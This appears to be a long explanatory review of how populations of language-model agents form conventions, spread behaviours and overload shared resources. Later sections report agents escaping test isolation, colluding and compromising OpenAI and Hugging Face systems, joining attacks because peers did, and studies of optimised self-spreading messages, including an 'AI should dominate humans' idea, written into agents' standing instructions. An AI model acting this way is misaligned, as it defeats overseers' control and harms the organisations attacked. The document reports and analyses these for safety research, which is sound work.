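(The 2025 preprint gave 63% for three agents.) The calculation assumes that "White" wins only if it gets more than 60% of the early choices. When agents choose at random, the typical deviation from an even split is 50/√N percentage points, where N is the number of agents. That is 16 points for ten agents and less than 2 for a thousand, so a small group often exceeds 60% by luck and a large one almost never does. Because the 60% threshold was chosen to fit the results, their agreement with the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

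The same reasoning helps explain why the group size at which outcomes became certain varied so much. If the line is ten times closer to an even split, a group needs a hundred times as many agents to make the effect of chance negligible. Two agents were enough for every run to end the same way when Llama chose between "short" and "tall", but QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 when choosing between "Black" and "White".

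Group size can also change which word wins. Llama agents with no history prefer "straight" to "gay", and the reversal towards "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more. In very small groups, the first few choices decide the outcome, and those choices reflect the agents' initial preference. Larger groups take longer to agree, so the agents' responses to experience have time to outweigh that preference.

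Drawing on these results, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) treats variation between runs as one sign that a group has a norm, since a norm could have been different. By that standard, the same word in the same game could be a norm in a small group and something closer to a fixed trait in a large one.

### How to simulate a million agents

No one ran thousands of live language models to get these figures. With two words, an encounter can go four ways, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have

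1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

different histories. Flint et al. gave each model every history and recorded the probability it assigned to each word. In the simulations, an agent looks up its current history in this table and picks a word at random with the recorded probabilities. The team used the method for groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir's announcement of the study for City St George's, University of London (2026).

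To check the table, Flint et al. collected 1,000 ordinary text answers from Phi-4 for each of the 64 possible histories of three encounters. The answers differed significantly from the recorded probabilities in four cases, and chance alone would produce about three. They also ran live groups of various sizes for two word pairs with Phi-4 and one with Llama, and the outcomes closely matched the simulations. This is good evidence that the table can replace the model in this game, although the live comparison used only 20 to 50 runs per point.

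The shortcut depends on the prompt asking for the word before the reason, so that the choice comes at a known place in the output. If an agent reasons before it answers, a tester would have to estimate each probability from many complete answers.

### The equation for a very large group

Flint et al. also derived a mean-field equation for the limit of infinitely many agents, in which luck averages out. Let x_k be the fraction of agents with history k, and let P_k(i, j) be the probability that an agent with history i moves to history k after meeting an agent with history j. Then

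dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The double sum adds up all the meetings that leave an agent with history k. The term −x_k removes the agents that had history k before, because every encounter rewrites a memory. At a fixed point the two terms balance, so the fractions stop changing. Full agreement is a fixed point if an agent that remembers only one word always repeats it.

A fixed point matters in practice only if it is stable. Suppose everyone agrees and one agent slips, saying the other word. The slip enters two memories, the agent's and its partner's, and stays there for five encounters. If those memories lead to fewer than one further slip on average, the disturbance dies out and the agreement is stable, but if they lead to more than one, the disturbance grows. Formally, the largest eigenvalue of the linearised equation is the rate at which a small disturbance eventually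 grows, or shrinks if the value is negative.

For GPT-4o, this rate is −0.62 when all agents say "White" and −0.92 when all say "African", so both agreements are stable. For Llama, it is +0.43 for "White" and −0.45 for "African", so only agreement on "African" is stable. With "less" and "more", both of Llama's rates are positive, so a large group cannot stay agreed on either word and the agents go on using both.

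As with majority copying, tests from one starting state can miss a regime. Every group of 1,000 GPT-4o agents that started with empty memories settled on "African", but the equation implies that a group that already agrees on "White" will stay there. Empty memories lie in the basin of attraction of "African", and a large group has too little randomness to leave it. But 28% of the groups of ten ended on "White", which shows that a second regime exists.

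The equation can also overestimate stability. It gives a Llama group that agrees on "short" a rate of −0.07, which is barely stable. But when Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 such agents from the same response table, with every memory full of "short", the group abandoned the word without any outside push. This is probably because the stability check assumes that agents in full agreement never slip. When the pull back to agreement is this weak, a small but steady rate of slips may be enough to end the agreement.

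### Losing unanimity and gaining certainty

In the work on majority copying, groups of several older models stopped reaching unanimity above a certain size. That result need not conflict with these findings, because it can be certain which option will win even if some members still dissent.

Those majority copiers occasionally dissented even when the whole group agreed, whereas a naming-game agent with five matching encounters in memory almost never deviates. The list of votes in their prompts also gets longer as the group grows, while a naming-game agent reads about five encounters regardless of group size.

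The two kinds of experiment give consistent results on which side wins. If majority copiers have a preference and start from an even split, they drift towards the preferred side, and chance affects the outcome less in larger groups. Large groups can also lose order in the naming game. Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young" agreed when they were small but stayed mixed above a critical size. Whether increasing group size produces order or disorder depends on how the agents respond to what they see, so neither result applies to large groups in general.

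### How few agents can overturn a convention

A group that has settled on one word can still switch to another if some members always use that other word, whatever happens. Researchers call these members a committed minority, and the smallest number of them that can convert everyone else is the critical mass.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of committed minorities on groups of people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put 194 volunteers into ten online groups of 20 to 30, where random pairs tried to give the same name to a picture of a face and earned money when they succeeded. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a new one. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name by the last round. In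 the other five, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the others adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the new name took hold in the group with one more confederate but not in the other.

A short calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. Centola and colleagues modelled each person as choosing the name that had been more common among their recent partners, with a memory of about 12 encounters. Let C be the committed fraction and y the fraction of the others who use the new name. A random partner then uses it with probability

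s = C + (1 − C)y.

A person switches when more than half of the 12 remembered partners used the new name, and a coin toss settles ties. When the committed minority is 21% of the group (C = 21%), this process stops after about 2% of the others have switched. Above about 24.2%, it continues until everyone has switched, because each convert makes the new name common enough to convert more people. In bifurcation terms, the old convention's attractor disappears at this threshold. Simulations by Centola and colleagues gave almost the same threshold for large groups, 24.3%.

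The threshold depends heavily on how many past encounters each member remembers, since encounters with a few committed partners can easily make up most of a short memory. The same calculation gives about 17% for a memory of five encounters and 11% for three. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value.

Ashery and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment with language models. Every agent began with a memory full of one letter, and committed agents then pushed the other. Ashery and colleagues report these critical masses:

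| Model | Group size | Agents needed to overturn the favoured letter | Agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters and the others five. If agents followed the majority of their memories and had no preference between the letters, about four committed agents would be enough to overturn a convention in a group of 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet groups needed close to that number in both directions, which fits their nearly even split between the letters when they started with no established convention. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any committed agents, but it took ten to move them from M to Q. In Llama 2 groups, two thirds of the agents had to be committed to overturn the favoured letter.

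These numbers come from ten runs per test, or three for Llama 3. Most of the tests allowed only 30 rounds for the change, so a smaller minority might succeed given more time. The results are also weak evidence about people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulation with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology". That criticism matters less for questions about how the models themselves behave.

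A group that is stable when left alone is not necessarily robust to a committed agent. After agreeing on M, undisturbed Llama 3 groups never deviated from it, while Llama 3.1 groups deviated slightly and then returned. But a single agent committed to Q disrupted the Llama 3 groups far more than the Llama 3.1 groups, so observing only undisturbed groups would have suggested the wrong ranking of robustness.

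### Why removing the minority may not help

A group converted by a committed minority can stay converted after the minority is removed. De Marzo and colleagues measured this effect, called hysteresis, in groups where each agent could see everyone's opinions. They added 35 stubborn agents that always chose "biological sex classification" to 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that favoured "gender self-identification". The group switched, and it did not switch back when the stubborn agents were removed. On the choice between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the group has only one stable state for that pair.

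The Curie–Weiss equation needs only one more term to describe this. Let z be the number of stubborn agents per ordinary agent, s their opinion (+1 or −1), and u the margin among all the agents, stubborn ones included. The group settles where

u = tanh[β(u + h)] + z(s − u),

with β the majority force and h the agents' own leaning. Take β = 2 and h = 0.1. Tipping a group from the side it disfavours to the side it prefers then takes about 11 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones. Tipping it the other way takes about 28. Between those values, and with no stubborn agents at all, the group can be on either side, depending on its past.

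De Marzo and colleagues traced this loop for the gender pair by moving step by step from 30 stubborn agents on one side to 30 on the other and back. The ordinary agents kept no memories, so their current opinions were the only record of the group's history. Across models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the calculated values. The researchers allowed only 50 update steps before measuring at each new setting, so a slower sweep might have produced a narrower loop.

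The same should hold in the naming game whenever both words are stable. After a successful takeover, every agent's memory is full of the new word, so the old word does not return when the committed agents leave. An operator who removes them would still have to push the group back over the threshold to restore the old word.

### Where the committed agents sit

In all the naming-game results so far, any agent could meet any other. Passaro and colleagues placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using the response tables and word pairs from Flint et al. On one network, most agents had only a few neighbours but some hubs had up to a hundred. The median critical mass there was 16% when the committed agents were placed at random, 35% when they had the fewest neighbours and 3% when they occupied the hubs.

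When committed agents were placed at random, GPT-4o and Phi-4 groups were easier to overturn on networks than when everyone could meet. So were QwQ-32B groups that had agreed on the less favoured word. For GPT-4o groups that had agreed on the favoured word, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn them fell from 17% to 12% when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Llama's favoured word, by contrast, was harder to dislodge on networks. A test in which everyone can meet may therefore overstate or understate a group's resistance, depending on the model.

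Which agents could meet sometimes changed the convention a group chose. Groups of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any two agents could meet, but chose "he" 95% of the time when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Llama groups of that size never agreed on "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did with four fixed neighbours. Constantly reshuffling the neighbours prevented agreement, which shows that it depended on agents keeping the same neighbours.

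### What a sweep of group sizes finds and costs

Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the study by Flint et al., concluded in Quadir's announcement that testing one group size is not enough and "you have to sweep the range". The Llama results support this. A test with four agents would have shown a preference for "straight" but missed the reversal in larger groups. A small test would also have missed the word pairs on which Llama groups stop agreeing as they grow.

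The effects of size can sometimes be extrapolated, so Quadir's further claim that they cannot is too strong. For GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African", applying the square-root rule for luck to the 72% at ten agents predicts 97% at a hundred, and the simulations gave 98%. A tester cannot tell from small groups alone whether a given case will behave like this one or like Llama's reversal, but can find out by using the response table to simulate a group of any size.

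The number of model calls required depends on whether such a table is feasible. In a live game each encounter takes two calls, so a run with N agents and T rounds takes 2NT calls. Over 15 rounds, that is 720 calls for 24 agents and 300,000 for 10,000 agents, and a hundred runs at the larger size would take 30 million. The table needs only 1,365 histories per word pair, after which the whole sweep can be computed without calling the model again.

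But the table grows very quickly as the game gets more complex. A memory of ten encounters gives about 1.4 million histories, and ten words with a memory of five give about ten billion. Listing every history is impractical for agents that write freely to one another. Flint et al. tested a version in which agents also exchanged short justifications. Groups still developed preferences that single agents lacked, and these still strengthened with group size, but the expense limited the range of sizes, and it is not known whether reversals occur in this version. A sweep is therefore easiest for agents far simpler than those companies deploy. The four models are also well behind the current frontier, and their thresholds may not carry over to newer ones.

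Even a complete sweep of group sizes needs more than one starting state, because "White" disappeared from GPT-4o's results as agents were added, although agreement on it remained stable. With a limited budget, it makes more sense to test a few sizes, each about ten times the last, and to start some runs from full agreement on each option. In a two-word game, these extra starting states triple the number of runs at each size. A few more runs with committed agents, some of them at the best-connected positions, would show how easily each agreement can be overturned.

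## When a behaviour spreads from agent to agent

An agreement in the naming game is stable if one slip leads to fewer than one further slip on average. The same test applies to anything agents can pass on, such as a false belief or a shortcut that breaks the rules. Overturning a convention usually takes a committed minority, but some behaviours need only one persuasive message to pass from one agent to the next, so a single agent can start a large outbreak.

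### The threshold at one

When an agent adopts a new behaviour, it may pass it to other agents, which may pass it on in turn. Mathematicians call this a branching process. Let R be the average number of agents to which each adopter passes the behaviour while almost all the others are still unaffected. If R is below 1, the spread dies out after an average of 1/(1 − R) adopters in total, including the first, which is two for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can keep spreading until it runs short of unaffected agents.

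Even then it may die out by luck, because the first few adopters may happen to pass it to nobody. Let s be the chance that one starting agent sets off a large outbreak. Each agent that receives the behaviour from it then has the same chance s of setting off a large outbreak, so the expected number of recipients that do so is Rs. If the number of recipients follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent and individually unlikely events, the chance that none of them does so is e^(−Rs). Hence

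s = 1 − e^(−Rs).

For R up to 1, the only solution is s = 0. Above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the chance of a large outbreak. If several agents start the behaviour independently, a large outbreak is avoided only if none of them causes one.

| R | One starting agent | Three starting agents | Ten starting agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 44% | 86% |
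| 1.5 | 58% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A system with R = 1.1 is past its threshold, yet the behaviour will die out in 82% of test runs that start with one agent. There is a 38% chance that it will die out in all of five such runs. One run that starts with ten agents is as likely to reveal the danger as ten separate runs, provided the group is large enough that the ten chains of spread don't overlap.

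Small groups make the threshold harder to find. Even in a very large group, a run that starts with one agent showing the behaviour reaches 20 or more adopters about 11% of the time when R = 0.9 and 27% of the time when R = 1.1. A tester with 30 agents and a handful of runs could not tell these two systems apart, although the behaviour could take hold among thousands of agents only in the second.

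### Connections, group size and hubs

The agents can be drawn as points, with a line between any two if the behaviour would pass between them. While lines are scarce, the agents form small separate clusters. If the lines fall at random, one cluster begins to span the network once agents have more than one line each on average, which physicists call percolation. The average number of lines per agent is R, and a starting agent sets off a large outbreak exactly when it belongs to the spanning cluster. The cluster's share of the network is therefore also s. A large outbreak reaches only about 18% of the agents at R = 1.1, and about 58% at R = 1.5. The transition is continuous because the share grows from zero.

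Whether a behaviour reaches the threshold for spreading can depend on group size. R is the chance p that one encounter passes the behaviour on, multiplied by the number of unaffected agents that each adopter meets. If p is 0.5 and any two agents have a 1% chance of meeting, R is about 0.25 in a group of 50 and about 5 in a group of 1,000. It passes the threshold of 1 at roughly 200 agents. If each agent instead meets a fixed number of others, R does not depend on group size.

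In *Critical Mass*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Jenkins derives critical values of group size, network density and communication bandwidth, and claims that collusion sustains itself above them. The paper compares this change to percolation on a random network. It also defines a reproduction number for corrupted behaviour that spreads between agents that trust one another. The abstract reports that simulations with various networks and kinds of agent confirmed the predictions, but gives no threshold values, group sizes or model names. The arithmetic of branching makes such thresholds plausible, but simulations can show whether language-model agents follow it only if the simulated agents respond as real ones do.

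A few highly connected agents, or hubs, can push a network past its threshold even if the total number of connections stays the same. Suppose that every agent has four connections and that each connection passes the behaviour on with probability 0.2. An adopter received the behaviour through one connection and can pass it along the other three, so R = 0.6 and the spread dies out. If 95% of the agents instead have three connections and the remaining 5% have 23 each, the average is still four. But 29% of connections from any agent now lead to a hub, which can pass the behaviour along 22 others, so R rises to 1.55.

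In this network, an ordinary starting agent sets off a large outbreak about 16% of the time and a hub about 75% of the time. A tester who picks starting agents at random will pick a hub in only one run in twenty, on average. Defences also work best at hubs. Making all the hubs immune lowers R to about 0.3, whereas immunising the same number of randomly chosen agents leaves it near 1.5.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

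In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how readily language-model agents pass on ideas that come with a request to spread them. They had a language model rewrite the starting instructions over many rounds and kept the versions that spread best. The results therefore show how readily optimised messages can spread, but provide little evidence about how often such messages would arise unprompted.

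In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One of them started with an idea and could only send messages. Another agent counted as converted only if its final memory file clearly advocated the idea. Advocacy for AI welfare spread with every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, whose agents did not record it in memory. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. When the starting agent could reach the rest of the group only through one intermediary, the ideas usually did not spread beyond that intermediary.

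Six agents are too few to show whether spread can sustain itself, because the starting agent can convert everyone directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore also ran chains of encounters. In each encounter, two agents talked, then lost their conversation history and kept only the files they had written. Each converted agent then met new ones. The team ran a fixed number of encounters at every step and used the share that ended in conversion to estimate p, the probability that an encounter converts an agent. They note that the spread tends to grow if each converted agent meets more than 1/p others.

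Some of the messages asked agents to take an action, such as creating a file with an advertisement in it. After a small initial drop, these spread at a nearly constant rate from step to step. How often an agent converted others depended heavily on where it stored the message. Of the converted agents, 88% wrote it into a file of standing instructions that they reread at the start of every session, and 55% of their encounters produced another conversion. The others stored it elsewhere and converted another agent in only 17% of encounters, mostly because they never mentioned the message. For the spread to sustain itself, an agent needs to meet about two others at the 55% rate and about six at the 17% rate. Whether agents can edit their own standing instructions may therefore determine whether a system crosses that threshold.

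Averaged over both kinds of agent, p was about 0.5. If every converted agent met exactly three others and the encounters were independent, R would be about 1.5, and one conversion would set off a large outbreak 76% of the time. If the number of agents each one converts followed a Poisson distribution with the same R, the chance would be 58%. It is lower because the number varies more than when every agent has exactly three encounters, so more agents convert nobody. The chance falls further if a few agents do most of the converting. With a geometric distribution, which is more uneven than the Poisson, it is 33%. An estimate of R alone is therefore not enough to predict how many tests will look safe.

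The content could change as it spread. One message about American dominance drifted over several steps into concern for the computing infrastructure the agents ran on. A monitor that searched for the original idea would have missed the later versions, which spread just as well.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the action messages and Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions that warned of self-spreading ideas protected it almost completely, even against messages evolved to overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes talked converted agents out of the idea. In a simulated social network, messages alone failed to spread. The team also found several attempts to spread such ideas on Moltbook, a real social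 network for AI agents, but no evidence of great success.

A warning protects the agent that has it and also stops that agent from passing the behaviour on. If a fraction v of randomly chosen agents is immune, R falls to R(1 − v), so immunity in a third of the agents is enough to stop a behaviour with R = 1.5. A defence that makes agents suspicious of one another could also make them collaborate less well. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* by simulating teams with one compromised member.

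### Influence that weakens on the way

In a branching process, an agent either adopts the behaviour or does not, and each new adopter is as infectious as the last. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, studied a subtler influence that does not fit this model. Some three-digit numbers make a language model slightly more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. The team told the first of six Qwen2.5-7B agents to love such a number and had the agents pass messages down a chain. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal, then asked every agent to name its favourite animal.

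Any conversation about numbers could change the agents' answers, so the baseline is conversations about random numbers. On average, the numbers linked to "lion" made the first agent say "lion" 20 times as often as random numbers did. The third agent said it five times as often, and the sixth twice as often. Across ten animals, the effect was statistically significant in nearly all the results for the first three agents, but for only three animals by the sixth agent.

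The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, *Thought Virus* compared numbers that had made a single agent more accurate on a test of common misconceptions with numbers that had made it less accurate. The average difference was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, at about 71% accuracy, and 0.4 for the third, at about 74%. The paper's original subtitle used the term "viral misalignment", but the version listed for the ICML conference uses "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the evidence better.

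A chain cannot show growth, because each agent has only one successor. Weckbecker and colleagues expect networks with hubs to be more vulnerable, but they tested only one-way and two-way chains. It is worrying that the messages contain nothing for a filter to catch. But the bias fades with distance, so extra connections would have to reinforce it repeatedly before it could take over a large group.

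Agents can also pick up bad behaviour that nobody planted. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary language-model agents became more anti-social after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives a model, often made the behaviour worse. The warning in *Mind Viruses* may have worked better because it described what agents should look out for, whereas repeating the system prompt only restates their role.

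### Copying outside the laboratory

Between late May and late June 2026, AI agents undergoing timed tests at OpenAI left messages for one another on a few small public wikis. Nobody had asked them to, and they kept no memory between runs. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the edits made under 1,201 usernames in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. The record shows what each agent could see before it wrote, but not what it read.

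The agents copied words in proportion to how often they appeared in the usernames they could see. If six of the last thirty usernames contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers also put it in theirs. A simple model reproduced how often each word appeared. In the model, every newcomer builds a name from three words, inventing each word 7% of the time and otherwise copying it from one of the last thirty names.

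This model is a branching process just below its threshold of R = 1. While a name is among the last thirty, each word in it is copied 0.93 times on average, so R = 0.93 and a new word should appear about 14 times in total. In the record, 256 distinct words appeared 4,128 times, an average of 16. The most popular, "Open", was in 432 usernames. A behaviour can therefore become very common even if R never exceeds 1 and the behaviour is no better than its rivals, as long as new agents keep arriving and copying.

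De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer everyone who comes later. The agents followed what they saw most closely for terms coined on the wiki, and least closely where they already had habits, such as how to format numbers. When the page an agent was editing and the latest edits elsewhere favoured different forms, the agent followed the page 72% of the time. Someone who wanted to plant a convention would need access only to the pages the agents were about to read, not to the models.

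### The Hugging Face incident

A far more serious case followed in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed, including agents adopting goals from one another. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, so the tests became an unplanned test of a group.

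Researchers from the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' reasoning and messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were in unauthorised contact and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 in contact at the height of the attack, more than 90% took part. Agents often recognised that the activity was outside their task and joined anyway.

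Some agents cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation quotes one agent's reasoning that it should go on because of "peers doing it". It is unclear how common this was. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. No category covered agents that joined because others already had, and the researchers did not check the classifications closely.

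The 90% figure cannot be used as the chance of transmission, because the investigators' data covered only the agents that made contact, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Will Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that saw their peers' example may therefore have been mostly those already inclined to follow it, and they may have used it to justify what they were doing anyway. The agents were also near-copies of one another with similar problems, so some might have reacted to the same opportunity in the same way without peer influence.

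Training may also have made transmission more likely. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they learned to work together. If so, the same models might respond differently to peers after a change in training, and an estimate of R from this incident would not carry over to their successors.

An experiment could separate these explanations by taking agents that had not begun to cheat, showing some of them their peers' messages and others none, and comparing how many in each group misbehaved. The investigators could not run this experiment on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because they had no access to it.

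## Overload and collapse when similar agents act alike

Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack may have acted alike simply because they were near-copies. Copies of a model share its tendencies, so if one makes a bad choice, others in the same situation will probably make it too. This can happen without behaviour spreading between agents or the group reaching a critical size. The similarity is often harmless, but it becomes dangerous when the agents rely on a limited resource, such as a server or a road, because too many of them may try to use it at once.

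### What a thousand copies are worth

Suppose each of N agents either sends a request to a server or doesn't, and sends one with probability p. Write the choice as 1 or 0, so that its variance is σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the choices of any two agents, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose alike. The variance of the total number of requests is the sum of N individual variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of agents that send a request:

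(σ²/N)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For n independent agents, the variance of that share would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which is the effective number of independent agents. A thousand agents with ρ = 0.1 vary like about 10 independent ones. Adding more copies barely helps, because n can never exceed 1/ρ.

The formula comes from survey statistics, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies it to teams of language models. A correlation of ρ = 0.1 is easy to overlook. If each agent sends a request half the time, two agents make the same choice 50% of the time when they are independent and 55% of the time with this correlation.

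Agents that never communicate can still be correlated if they all see something that changes from one occasion to the next, such as a price or a status report. Suppose it moves every agent's probability of sending a request up or down together, by about 16 percentage points in a typical round, and each agent then decides independently. With an average probability of one half, that produces ρ = 0.1. The table shows how often requests would exceed the capacity of a server that can handle 60% of the agents at once. (It assumes that the shared probability follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.)

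| Agents | Capacity | Overload if agents are independent | Overload if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 17% | 26% |
| 100 | 60 | 2% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 600 | less than one in a billion | 28% |

Adding agents makes a system safer if they act independently, because their individual variations cancel out, but not if their behaviour is correlated. A tester who runs ten agents would need a few hundred rounds to tell a 17% failure rate from a 26% one, yet at full size the system with the lower rate would almost never fail, while the other would fail more than a quarter of the time.

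Measured correlations can be far higher than 0.1. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put agents in groups of four and did not let them communicate. Each agent decided whether to participate, and the group's loss was (f − ⅓)², where f is the share that participated. The prompts also contained an identifier, a long random number irrelevant to the task. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to participate when the identifier fell in the lowest third of its range. When each agent had a different identifier, this worked about as well as having each agent roll a die.

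When all four agents had the same identifier, they still participated about a third of the time on average. But 91% of the GPT-6 Sol groups and 88% of the Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about 20% for independent choices, and the loss was 3.5 to 3.8 times the independent value. For four agents the formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 3ρ, so ρ was roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and the four agents were equivalent to little more than one independent agent. Checking each agent's participation rate would not have revealed the problem. When the agents were also told to choose at random and independently of the others, 61% and 69% of groups were still unanimous.

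Similar figures appear when models give judgments. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. Using models from several companies removes only part of the correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges, which corresponds to an average correlation ρ of about 0.44.

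### Why a fixed capacity fails suddenly

A server that can handle 600 requests a round completes all of them if 590 arrive each round. If 610 arrive, it rejects ten, which return in the next round along with another 610. After 100 rounds, 1,000 requests are waiting. The control parameter is the load, meaning demand divided by capacity, and a 3% increase takes the system from no backlog to one that grows without limit. The failure is worse if waiting agents retry more often, or if rejecting requests uses capacity that could have gone to completing them.

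*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which a job queue failed in much this way. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests per job. Asking more often makes sense for one agent when the others are doing it, but the extra requests make it harder for every agent to get a place. Anthropic does not say how many jobs an orderly group could have completed, so the run is better evidence of runaway demand than of lost work.

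Mixing different kinds of agents does not always reduce overload. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete repeatedly for a resource that between one and six of them could use at once. When fewer than about half could use it, diverse models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than simple identical agents did. With more capacity, the diverse learners did better. But the paper calculated the simple agents' results by assuming that each agent requests access independently, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. This assumption gives them average demand equal to capacity and uncorrelated requests, which real copies of a model would first have to achieve.

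In Johnson's account of the learners, some versions split into two opposed blocs of three and one loner. If the blocs choose independently of one another and each acts as one, the variance of total demand is proportional to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 49 if all seven moved together and 7 if all were independent. So the size of the largest bloc relative to capacity matters more than the number of different models.

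### The same information for everyone

The effective number describes how much total demand fluctuates, not its average. If every agent always chooses the same server, total demand doesn't vary, but the server is overloaded every time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) produced almost exactly this with current models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

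In one test, nine agents each had one unfinished job and one round left. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. An outdated status report listed A as unavailable, but every agent also saw a correct record that A had just served a request. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent nearly every request to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite leaned towards B and completed fewer than five.

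Each agent had used good evidence sensibly, but with the other eight at A, an agent would have been better off choosing B, where it was certain to succeed, than A, where its chance was two in three. If each agent had chosen at random and independently, with a 74% chance of picking A, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that nine of them were competing changed nothing.

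Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in another, each saw a different one. The full set of prompts across all groups was the same in both conditions.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
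| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

GPT-6.1 Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when agents in a group shared a number and 158 when they didn't. A single-agent test would find no difference, because only the grouping of agents changed. Whether the remedy works also depends on the model, as Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A whatever the number.

When six jobs were waiting instead of nine, or when there was a second round to finish them, Claude Haiku 5.5 still sent every job to A, and every job that could be completed was completed. The same behaviour can therefore pass a test under light load but waste a quarter of the capacity under a heavier one.

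Agents can swing back and forth together between options when they see how many others have chosen each one. In a version of the server task without a failure, 16 GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received. All 16 went to A, the ten it turned away all went to B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. They finished sooner when the counts were hidden. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) links this behaviour to a long line of research on the El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't full. When they reason alike, attendance swings above and below the bar's capacity.

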